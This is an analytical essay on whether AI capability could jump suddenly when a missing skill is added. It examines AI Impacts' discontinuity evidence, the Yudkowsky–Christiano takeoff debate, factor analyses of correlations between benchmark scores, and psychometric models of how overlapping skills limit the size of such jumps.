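# Bottleneck arguments for sudden AI progress when skills overlap

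## The missing-piece argument and its assumption of separate skills

Forecasters disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems will become more useful gradually or in a jump. Most work takes several skills at once, so a system that lacks only one of them may get almost nothing done. The missing-piece argument, an old reason for expecting a jump, holds that adding the missing skill to an otherwise strong system makes its other skills usable too, producing a large, sudden gain.

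*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, states the missing-piece argument briefly under the name "uneven skills". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the whole range of human intellectual ability. According to the argument, a machine must reach a minimum level on each of many axes of ability before it can replace a person at a task. Machines are uneven, so by the time the slowest axis reaches its minimum, the others have probably gone well past theirs. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars. By the time these cars are safe enough to drive in all circumstances, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, and bicycle safety might then jump as the cars become common. Similarly, the first system that can do a variety of jobs as well as a person should be much better than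 a person on some axes.

Suppose a task needs five skills, a system is scored on each from 0 to 10, and its output equals its lowest score. With scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2, output is 2. Raising the last score to 9 raises output to 9, four and a half times as much, though the other four skills have not changed. A task like this, where the worst of the necessary skills limits performance, is a weakest-link task. The requirement that currently limits performance is the bottleneck. Here that is the fifth skill, so raising the other four from 9 to 10 while the fifth stayed at 2 would add nothing.

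Now suppose that all five scores were once 2. Raising them all to 9 takes 35 points of improvement. The first 28 points, which went into the four leading skills, did not raise output, and the last 7 produced the entire increase. But this arithmetic does not imply that the fifth skill improves quickly. If it rises by a point a year, output does too, so the example produces a jump only if the fifth skill improves all at once.

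AI Impacts' version assumes less, because its task has an entry requirement. Suppose a road authority admits any car that scores at least 5 on every skill. A car that scores 9, 9, 9, 9 and 4.9 is kept off the road. When its last score reaches 5.0, it is admitted with four skills that are each 4 points above the requirement. This surplus is the amount by which a system's other skills exceed what a task needs when the last requirement is met. Here the last skill can improve gradually and cyclists will still see a jump, since a 9 at noticing bicycles is useful in itself. (Under the strict minimum rule, output would be only 5, and the surplus would have no effect until the fifth skill rose further.) So the argument needs either a last skill that improves suddenly, or an entry requirement together with a surplus that is useful once the system is admitted.

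### What counts as sudden

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past trends would predict. It expresses the size of the jump in years of progress at the previous rate. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts' collection of historical cases, gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, until a new invention raised it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts classes discontinuities of 10 to 100 years as moderate and those of 100 years or more as large.

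In this report, "sudden" means that many years of progress at the earlier rate happen at once, with ten years as a reasonable minimum. A very steep trend isn't sudden if it was already that steep. In the five-skill example, suppose output had been growing by half a point a year. If the fifth skill rises from 2 to 9 within a year, output makes fourteen years' progress in one, a discontinuity of 13 years. If the same rise takes seven years, each year adds about one year of progress beyond the old trend, and after a reading or two the forecaster draws a steeper trend line.

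The measure depends on which trend line the forecaster draws, and so does any claim that an AI result was or was not sudden. The *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if the trend was hyperbolic (already speeding up toward a vertical rise).

AI Impacts examined 38 trends for such jumps and found discontinuities of at least ten years in 20 of them and of at least a century in 15. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century that clearly broke with a well-formed trend. The group picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it offers these results only as a loose upper bound on how often jumps happen. Two of the cases come from AI, and neither shows a discontinuity of more than ten years. One is the ratings of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018.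 The other is AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, but the trend before it is based on only two years of data, so this result is weak evidence.

### Replacement and assistance

AI Impacts makes two replies to the uneven-skills argument. One is that the effect, if real, is not specific to AI. It should appear whenever one kind of process replaces another, as when engines replaced horses. Such replacements are not rare, but large discontinuities are, so uneven skills can't often produce them. This seems right, but it depends on the historical record being complete. AI Impacts concedes that the record might miss some jumps of this type, because they could look like a new thing going from zero to one, which the group counts separately, or could occur in quantities that nobody measures well.

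The other reply is that a machine lacking one skill can still be useful if a person who has that skill works with it. Drivers already benefit from computers that find the route, so the arrival of self-driving cars will bring no jump in how well cars navigate. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that an animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive, whereas an AI system can be worth a lot without being good at every part of a job, because people can do the rest.

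AI Impacts allows an important exception for strengths that can't be transferred from a machine to a person. If a computer reacts very fast but can't drive safely, a human driver can't gain its speed while still doing the steering. Navigation can be separated from steering, because the machine can name the road while the person turns the wheel. But reaction speed depends on the whole process of driving, so a person who does part of it limits how fast the car can respond.

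Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and a machine can do nine of those hours' work a hundred times faster. The machine's share now takes about five and a half minutes and the person's share still takes an hour, so the whole job goes roughly nine times faster. If the machine can also do the last hour's work at that speed, the job takes six minutes, which is a hundred times faster than at the start and about eleven times faster than when a person did the final tenth. This second gain is sudden only if the machine takes over the last hour all at once. If the person's share shrinks to half an hour, then to ten minutes, then to two, the job speeds up gradually.

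### Payoff thresholds

The entry requirement in the car example is a case of what AI Impacts calls a payoff threshold. Technical progress may be smooth even when the value people get from it is not. For example, the range of boats may increase gradually, but their value jumps when one can first reach the next island.

Real thresholds are seldom as crisp as that, since a boat with barely enough range will make the crossing on some days and fail on others. A common way to model this is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns a level of skill into a probability of success. The convenient scale for it is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of success probability to failure probability. If $p$ is the probability of success and $x$ the log-odds, then

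$$x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Suppose a skill improves so that $x$, the log-odds of success, rises in steps of two, from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4. The success rate then goes from about 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Each step multiplies the odds by the same amount (about 7.4), but the two middle steps each add 38 percentage points to the success rate, while the outer two each add only 10. Plotted against skill, the log-odds form a straight line, while the success rate stays low for a long time and then rises quickly. The threshold is the level of skill around which success goes from rare to common, here near $x = 0$.

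Whether the rush is sudden when measured in years of progress depends on how fast the skill improves. Going from 12% to 88% takes two years if the skill improves by two units of log-odds a year, and forty years if it improves by a tenth of a unit a year.

AI Impacts replies to the argument from payoff thresholds that if people can see a large reward ahead, they will put in effort to reach it until the effort has used up much of the gain. Suppose that guns were a hundred times more useful if they fired just above 500 metres a second than just below, and that current guns reach 100. Makers would then pay almost a hundred times as much to build the faster gun. Muzzle speed might jump, but value for money would hardly change because the better gun would also be much more expensive. On this view, the measures that people care about directly should be smoother than the technical ones, contrary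 to the threshold argument. AI Impacts presents this as theory and says it does not know how well supported it is. Its one supporting case is nuclear weapons, which advanced energy per unit of weight by about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate but brought no clear advance in cost-effectiveness. The group calls the evidence on cost weak.

AI Impacts' reply also has a gap. The gun makers in the story know that the prize lies at 500 metres a second. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page that sorts the versions of this debate, asks whether the reply assumes that developers can find the threshold in advance, rather than just know that one exists. It seems to. A developer who doesn't know which skill is the bottleneck, or how much of it is enough, can't spend up to the value of the prize on it.

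One variant of the argument sets the threshold at human-level performance. In an economy run by people, AI that went from slightly worse than people to slightly better might release a great deal of value at once. AI Impacts answers that there is no single threshold, because people differ widely in skill and the gap between person and machine varies by task. It would reconsider if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow on some dimension that matters everywhere.

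### The missing gear

Another version draws on human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago, yet only humans build power stations, so some small addition seems to have greatly expanded what humans could do. The wiki page distinguishes this "missing gear" from a "secret sauce", which is a big conceptual breakthrough. A missing gear is small but produces a large gain because of the machine it completes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects an abrupt transition, sketched a nearly pure example in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. In his sketch, chimpanzees already have perception, a library of concepts, memory for events and memory for practised skills, and adding some reflection produces a human.

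Yudkowsky had pointed out a difficulty with this image in an earlier essay, *Hard Takeoff*. Evolution can't literally have supplied a missing gear, because a machine without a necessary gear doesn't run, and all our ancestors functioned. He suggested that the final changes were in how the brain models or controls itself, or perhaps in motivation, in which case he would not expect the same jump in AI.

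The best-known reply comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that natural selection was mostly not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so small changes could bring large gains in those abilities. Traits that evolution selects for improve gradually, while other traits can change abruptly. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time, so usefulness should grow gradually.

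Yudkowsky was not persuaded. A precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability, he wrote, and chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it reached very wide ability by adding a few genes to a chimpanzee-like animal, so there are designs in which a small change completes a powerful mind. That conclusion is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish that developers who test for usefulness at every stage will come upon such a change all at once.

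A missing insight could still cause a sudden jump if researchers overlook it for long enough. Ngo put only 30% on people continually pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, and recalled how the field neglected neural networks after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. If an insight is worth more when more computing power is available, finding it late produces a bigger jump than finding it early. In the five-skill example, the surplus grows while nobody works on the fifth skill. Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast transition. Christiano, who expects gradual progress, still gives a fast transition about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

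### One skill absent, the others strong

The examples of the car in the garage, the five scores and the chimpanzee without reflection all treat skills as separate, so that each can be present, absent or improved without the others. Skills may instead overlap, meaning that they draw on common underlying abilities and so tend to improve together. Better vision that helps a car notice bicycles also helps it notice pedestrians, road signs and lane markings. When scores on many tests rise and fall together, statisticians often describe the pattern with a shared factor. They infer this unobserved quantity from the correlations, and it accounts for much of a system's performance on all the tests. Measured AI abilities do rise and fall together to a large extent.

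Yudkowsky's own account of understanding fits overlapping skills better than it fits a list of separate parts. In the 2021 exchange, he describes a "core of overlapping somethingness" that developed around chipping hand-axes and outwitting rivals and later extended to spaceships. On that account, the last step improves something all the skills use, and there may never have been a time when four skills were excellent and a fifth was missing.

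In the missing-piece argument, the size of the jump depends on how far the last skill can lag behind the others. If the fifth skill can stay at 2 while the others reach 9, raising it to 9 multiplies output by four and a half. If overlap has already raised the fifth skill to 7 by then, raising it to 9 increases output only from 7 to 9, a gain of less than a third. The original argument assumes that one skill can be absent or nearly absent while the others are strong.

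## How far measured AI skills overlap

AI skills overlap enough that a model's score in coding is a fairly good guide to its score in science. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) by rank correlation, which equals 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Pairs from the same category, such as two maths tests, had a median of 0.79, and pairs from different categories had a median of 0.68. (Epoch AI's methods note swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) So a coding test and a maths test typically rank models almost as similarly as two maths tests do.

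This agreement has less obvious implications for the missing-piece argument. Skills might rise together because they draw on a common ability, which would keep any one of them from falling far behind. But if they do so because developers work on all of them at once, a skill that developers overlook could lag far behind.

### From a table of scores to factors

Seventeen benchmarks make 136 pairs, so researchers use two related methods to condense the correlations. Both start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers rescale each column to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that all benchmarks count equally, and then correlate every pair of columns.

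Principal component analysis first finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component. The next component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the components account for all the variance. Suppose ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.7, and each test's scores are rescaled to a variance of 1. The total variance is then 10, and the first component accounts for $1 + 9 \times 0.7 = 7.3$ of it, or 73%. The other nine components account for 3% each. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for 10%.

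Factor analysis instead begins with an assumption about where scores come from. With a single shared factor, the rescaled score of model $i$ on test $j$ is

$$z_{ij} = \ell_j f_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the model's level on the factor, $\ell_j$ is the test's loading (how strongly its score depends on the factor), and $e_{ij}$ is the effect of anything peculiar to that test, such as an awkward answer format. The analyst can't observe the factor, but two tests should correlate at the product of their loadings, so the analyst picks the loadings that best reproduce the correlations. Ten tests that all correlate at 0.7 therefore have loadings of $\sqrt{0.7}$, about 0.84. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for, here 70%. The component analysis gave 73% because it has no error term, so it absorbs some of the test-specific variation. *Quantifying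 construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, describes component analysis as factor analysis with the error set to zero.

When there are several factors, each test has a loading on every one, and the analyst can rotate the factors without changing the fit. Similarly, a surveyor can give a town's position as distances north and east, or as distances north-east and north-west. So the same scores can yield one large factor and one small one, or two medium-sized ones.

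The analyst also has to decide how many factors to keep. Parallel analysis generates random tables of the same shape and keeps only the components that are larger than their random counterparts. The Kaiser rule keeps any component with a variance above 1, the variance of a single standardized test.

### One factor, three or eight

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply factor analysis to language models. They used the scores of 29 models released between June 2021 and January 2023, and found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The factors overlapped, with comprehension correlating at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling. The fit was also poor. As Kearns points out, it scored 0.70 on an index where social scientists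 usually want at least 0.90, which is not surprising with so few models.

Later studies used more data, and the larger ones tend to find a single dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. If all the loadings were equal, each would be about 0.87.

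The shared factor is smaller when the tests are more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies component analysis to a collection of benchmarks that includes games, video and computer use as well as maths and code. The first component explains about half the variance, and its largest weights are all positive. A second component is borderline by parallel analysis, and the rest look like noise. The second component has positive weights on tasks where the model acts as an agent, such as carrying out a series of steps on a computer, and negative weights on vision and very hard maths. A colleague of the analyst recognised this as the profile of Anthropic's Claude models, hence "Claudiness". Claude models fill the top places on this component, and OpenAI's GPT-5 is at the bottom.

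At the other extreme, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports a first component that explains 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, maths, science and code. The models range from Llama 2 in 2023 to the much stronger reasoning models of late 2024 and early 2025.

Krakauer nonetheless argues that the shared factor is weakening. On four of the tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models released after that. Four models are too few to show a trend, as Krakauer partly concedes. They allow at most three components, so the first must explain at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are. When Krakauer added the newer models to the older ones, the first component stayed above 90%.

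After removing the first component, Krakauer finds that seven of the ten pairs of tests correlate negatively, and takes this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the shared one. But most of this negative correlation follows from the arithmetic of removing that component. If five tests have nearly equal weights, removing it amounts to subtracting each model's average, so a score above the average has to be balanced by others below it. Even with no specialised abilities, the remaining correlations would average −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. Individual pairs do vary widely around that average. Competition maths and graduate-level science correlate at 0.59, as do school arithmetic and short programming tasks at 0.53, while school arithmetic and graduate science correlate at −0.80. This could mean that reasoning and routine execution are partly distinct skills, or only that models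 reached the ceiling on the easy tests first.

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 tasks, and gave them names such as long-document comprehension, specialised question answering and graduate-level reasoning. When the researchers held out a random 30% of the models, each factor reappeared in nearly the same direction.

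Much of the disagreement over the number of factors comes from choices the analysts made:

- **The tests.** Eight of the tasks used by Maimon and colleagues load heavily on long-document comprehension, and nearly all of them involve reading a passage and then answering questions about it or summarising it. Put eight reading tests in a table and a reading factor is likely to come out.
- **The stopping rule.** Maimon and colleagues kept factors until they had covered 85% of the variance. Haznitrama and colleagues stopped at one factor with 75%, and the 85% rule would have obliged them to add another.
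- **The rotation.** Maimon and colleagues assumed uncorrelated factors, which tends to divide a broad common ability among several of them.

So one study can find eight factors and another only one, even when skills overlap to much the same degree in both. The average correlation between tests is a better guide to overlap, and it is positive and at least moderate in every study that reports it.

### Size and release date

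Later and larger AI models are better at nearly everything, so their scores on different tests correlate, much as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged four to sixteen because both grow with age. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark by the evaluation group METR, whose results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark in the collection covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those on other tests.

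To remove the effect of release date, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each test over time and analysed how far each model lay above or below it. Although date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on individual tests, the average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. Models that are better than expected for their date in one subject are usually better than expected in the others. However, the sample is small, and the remaining correlation might come from model size, because developers release small and large models at the same time.

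Kearns tested whether model size explains the overlap, using a much bigger sample of 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly puzzle-like reasoning tasks. The thesis measures size by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The average correlation between question sets was 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average correlation fell to 0.48, and the largest component's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49%. Size therefore explains some of the overlap, but most of it remains.

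The thesis draws a stronger conclusion, that the general ability found in earlier studies is an illusion produced by model size. An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 question sets gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tests share. Kearns's preferred analysis, which adjusts for size and puts scores on a log-odds scale, divided the variance among three main factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. Without the adjustment for size, the log-odds analysis gave 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of scale therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adjusting for size made almost no difference. All three factors still rise with size, which accounts for 38% to 55% of the variation in each, so they are hardly independent of one another.

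Two limits apply to the 0.48 as well. Parameter count ignores how much text a model was trained on and how good that text was, so some of what remains may be due to better training. And open-model collections contain many near-copies. For a 2024 study on an earlier version of the same leaderboard, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac cut 3,862 models down to 591, partly to get rid of redundant ones, whereas Kearns removed only those with incomplete results. (Ilić and Gignac also found a dominant factor, with 66% of the variance.)

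Whether to subtract the effect of model size depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what kind of ability a test measures has good reason to subtract it. A forecaster may not, because growth in size is one way skills improve together. A developer can't make a network larger for maths alone. If larger networks are better at everything, the correlation that size produces is real overlap, and subtracting it understates how much skills overlap. Release date is harder to interpret, because newer models also benefit from more money, more specialised data and more work on the previous generation's weaknesses.

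### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could explain the benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities that each need separate work, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

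The history of AI has examples of both. DeepMind's program AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and then overtook specialised systems on a range of language tasks.

Benchmark scores can't easily distinguish the deep world from the contingent one, because the one-factor equation can describe both. In the deep world, $f_i$ is the ability of model $i$, while in the contingent world it is the amount the model's developer spent on improving everything. A company that doubles its budget and spreads the money evenly over maths, coding and science will produce a model that is better at all three, even if work on one does nothing for the others. In both worlds the scores rise together, every loading is positive and one factor dominates.

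A correlation also does not measure the level of a skill. Suppose three successive models score 5, 7 and 9 on coding and 1, 1.5 and 2 on some other skill. The two skills correlate perfectly, yet the gap between them has grown from 4 points to 7. If every model scored zero on the other skill, its scores would have no variance, and the analyst would have to leave that skill out of the table. The missing-piece argument depends on a skill whose level lags behind the others, so a dominant shared factor does not by itself refute the argument.

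Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had focused on agentic coding, and its models were excellent at it but not exceptional at advanced maths. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which would be odd if models improved at everything without it, although training on such data might transfer well to other tasks. Epoch AI suggests testing whether scores on an unusual benchmark, one that developers have not trained for, correlate with scores on the rest. However, outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on.

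Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this when they adapted three tests that psychologists use to assess people. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world. But one test in that score, which involves completing visual patterns, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Neither number is precise with so few models, but they suggest that a shared factor can cover most skills and leave some out.

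### Training on one domain

A more direct test is to train a model on one subject and measure how its performance on other subjects changes. That performance should improve in the deep world and stay the same in the contingent world.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same maths problems in different ways. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions written by a stronger model. Another learned by reinforcement, in which it attempted the problems and training strengthened whatever had led to correct final answers. The researchers then tested the copies on maths and on eight benchmarks in other areas.

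| Benchmark | Subject | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | competition maths | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 | competition maths | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA | graduate science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | questions in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
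| MC-TACO | common sense | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | detecting false content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on maths alone raised every score in the table, which would be hard to explain if the skills were unrelated. But the gains were uneven. Science rose by 15 points and programming by 11, while medicine rose by less than 3 and instruction-following by less than 1.

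Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain outside maths by the average relative gain in maths, so 100 would mean equal gains. For the four other reasoning benchmarks (science, programming, planning and medicine), they report an index of 80 for the reinforcement copy. Nearly all of this comes from planning, where a low starting score of 10.7 led to a relative gain of more than 500%. Without planning, the same formula gives about 15 for the other three. The planning gain also may not mostly reflect better planning. The starting model had not had the usual training in answering questions, so both copies may have learned to reason at length and give an answer in the expected form.

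The imitation copy fell on six of the eight benchmarks outside maths. This counts against the deep world in its pure form, because a single ability can't go up and down at once. But the model may not have lost the skills being tested. Its drop from 35.7 to 2.3 on HaluEval looks more like it stopped answering in the required format. In a wider survey of more than 20 publicly available reasoning models, Huan and colleagues found that most of the models that did well in maths had not carried their gains over to other areas. Models trained by reinforcement carried them over more consistently. The amount of overlap therefore depends partly on the training method, which a table of benchmark scores doesn't show.

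Several other experiments with reinforcement learning have found that skills transfer between some subjects but not others. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games improved algebra by 21.8%, even though the models did poorly on the games, and that training on logic improved work with graphs by 9.1%. The models had no training data from the subjects they were tested on. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on logic puzzles brought an untuned model to 68.4% on MATH500, close to the 69.0% scored by a version already tuned to follow instructions, but puzzle training often lowered coding scores.

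Models improved substantially at maths, code and science when trained on other subjects, but improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly when trained on those subjects directly. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) attributes the difference to pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. This text contains a great deal of maths, code and science, so training on almost any subject can draw out knowledge the model already has. Models learn little about logic, simulation and tables in pretraining, so training on other subjects has little to draw out. This would also explain why overlap looks so strong on standard benchmarks, most of which test subjects that pretraining covers well.

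In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained on logic scored about 97% on a logic test, while models trained on other subjects mostly levelled off at around 30%. Adding science training changed a maths score of 82.8% to either 83.3% or 77.8%, depending on which subject came first. These results fit neither of Epoch AI's worlds. They suggest that pretraining ties together a broad group of skills, while other skills are only loosely attached to that group.

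The model in the maths experiment has 14 billion parameters, which is small next to the leading systems, and larger models may transfer more. If the pattern holds for them too, a skill can lag about as far as the missing-piece argument needs, but only if it gets little coverage in pretraining. The logic result also shows that such a gap can close easily once someone trains for it. A missing skill would therefore hold back an otherwise strong system for long only if developers had failed to notice the gap or didn't know how to train the skill.

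## The weakest-link model rewritten for overlapping skills

How much a lagging skill hurts performance depends on how the task combines skills. A system that is weak at formal logic may still solve a puzzle by recalling a similar one, in which case the weakness matters little. If nothing can substitute for logic, the weakness is a bottleneck. Psychometrics, the statistics of mental tests, has a formula for each case that gives the probability of success on a single test question, called an item.

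### Sums and products

A compensatory model adds up the skills and then turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_k a_k\theta_k - d\Big).$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the test-taker's level on skill $k$, $a_k$ is the item's loading on that skill, $d$ is the item's difficulty and $\sigma$ is the same logistic curve as for payoff thresholds. Only the weighted total matters, so strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. A non-compensatory model puts each skill through its own logistic curve and multiplies the results:

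$$p = \prod_k \sigma(\theta_k - b_k).$$

The item now has a separate difficulty, $b_k$, on each skill. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) gives the example of the equation $x/5 + 3/10 = 2x$, which a pupil can solve only by knowing both fractions and equations. The product cannot exceed its smallest term, as *Comparison of Two Logistic Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models* (Spray, Davey and colleagues, 1990) points out. The product is therefore a smooth version of the minimum rule in the five-skill example, and a natural model of a weakest-link task.

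Suppose an item needs two skills, and a system has log-odds of +3 on one and −3 on the other, relative to the item's requirements. In the sum, both loadings are 1 and the difficulty is zero.

| Skill levels | Success, product | Success, sum |
|---|---|---|
| +3 and −3 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| +3 and +3 (weak skill improved) | 0.91 | above 0.99 |
| +9 and −3 (strong skill improved) | 0.05 | above 0.99 |

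In the product, the strong skill would succeed 95% of the time and the weak one 5%, so together they succeed a little under 5% of the time. Raising the weak skill to +3 makes success twenty times as likely. In the sum, the same improvement only doubles the success rate, because the strong skill was already making up for the weak one. In the last row, adding six units to the strong skill instead barely raises the success rate in the product, but in the sum it helps exactly as much as repairing the weak skill. A bottleneck exists only in the product, so the missing-piece argument depends on tasks behaving at least roughly like the product.

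Under the product rule, as with a single payoff threshold, success rises suddenly only if the weak skill improves quickly. Unlike the strict minimum, the product falls a little with each extra requirement. Ten skills all at +3 give 62% success, while the minimum rule would give 95%.

Real tasks usually fall between a sum and a product, and the available tools can change where. A system that is bad at long multiplication can write a short program to do it, unless the examiner forbids programs. So the same task may be close to a sum for one system and close to a product for another.

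### How far the weakest skill lags

For a task that does behave like a product, the size of the missing-piece effect depends on how far the weakest skill trails the rest. A simple calculation shows how overlap changes this distance. It is an illustration rather than an estimate for any real system. Let each of $k$ skills be a mixture of a shared factor $f$ and a part $e_j$ that belongs to that skill alone:

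$$s_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,f + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_j.$$

Take $f$ and all the $e_j$ to be independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one). Each skill then has a standard deviation of one, and any two skills correlate at $\rho$. Subtract the weakest skill from the average:

$$\bar{s} - \min_j s_j = \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\big(\bar{e} - \min_j e_j\big).$$

The shared factor cancels because it raises the average and the weakest skill equally, so general improvement leaves the distance between them unchanged. The average of the $e_j$ has expectation zero, and the smallest of $k$ standard normal draws is, on average, as far below zero as the largest is above it. The expected distance is therefore $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws. For ten draws, that maximum is 1.54 on average.

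If all the requirements are equal, this distance is the average surplus at the moment the weakest skill meets its requirement. In standard deviations, it comes to:

| Skills needed | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.73 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

(The average includes the weakest skill itself. Leaving it out makes the ten-skill figures a ninth larger.)

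Overlap shrinks the surplus slowly because of the square root. A correlation of 0.5 removes less than a third of it, and even a correlation of 0.9 leaves almost a third. In the column for 0.73, the median rank correlation that Epoch AI found between benchmarks, the surplus is about half what it would be with separate skills. Increasing the number of skills a task needs partly offsets the effect of overlap. A hundred skills that correlate at 0.9 leave about as much surplus as ten that correlate at 0.73.

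If all the skills improve by one standard deviation a year, a system that has just met its last requirement, with a surplus of 0.80 standard deviations, is about ten months ahead of one that only just meets every requirement. For that lead to be ten years, the skills would have to improve as slowly as 0.08 standard deviations a year.

The calculation treats the parts specific to each skill as fixed, but developers who notice a bottleneck will work on it, which reduces the surplus. Benchmark scores also contain noise, so the underlying skills probably correlate more strongly than the scores do, which also points to a smaller surplus.

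Unequal loadings have the opposite effect. Suppose nine skills have loadings of $\sqrt{0.9}$ on the shared factor and a tenth doesn't depend on it at all. A system two standard deviations above the mean on the factor would be expected to score about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on the nine skills and at the mean on the tenth, and any further rise in the factor would widen the gap. This resembles the training results on logic and simulation, which seemed only loosely connected to the other skills. The median correlation can be high even when a few skills are like this.

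### Uneven demands under a single factor

When the overlap is complete ($\rho = 1$), every skill equals the shared factor, so no skill can lag behind the others and the surplus in the table falls to zero. But the table assumes that the task requires the same level of every skill, and few tasks do.

Suppose a self-driving car has a single level of ability that it applies to every task. Keeping in lane requires a level of 3, reading road signs requires 4, and following a police officer's hand signals requires 7. An increase from 6.9 to 7 therefore makes the car ready for the road, with a surplus of 4 at lane-keeping and 3 at reading signs. As in the original argument, the car is much better than it needs to be at most of its work when it is first deployed, even though no skill was missing beforehand.

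When a system just meets the hardest requirement, its average surplus is the difficulty of that requirement minus the average difficulty. If the difficulties of $k$ requirements vary like normal draws with standard deviation $\tau$, the expected surplus is $\tau$ times the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws. With ten requirements and $\tau = 1$, this is again 1.54, so complete overlap with uneven demands leaves as much surplus as separate skills with even demands.

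When both skills and demands vary, their variances add, and the multiplier becomes $\sqrt{1-\rho+\tau^2}$. For ten requirements with $\tau = 1$, the expected surplus is 2.18 with separate skills and 1.54 with complete overlap, a reduction of only 29%.

Correlations between benchmarks contain no information about $\tau$, because they don't measure the level of any skill. Chemistry and memory scores could correlate perfectly across AI models even if every model exceeded a professor's knowledge of chemistry but retained no conversation for more than an hour.

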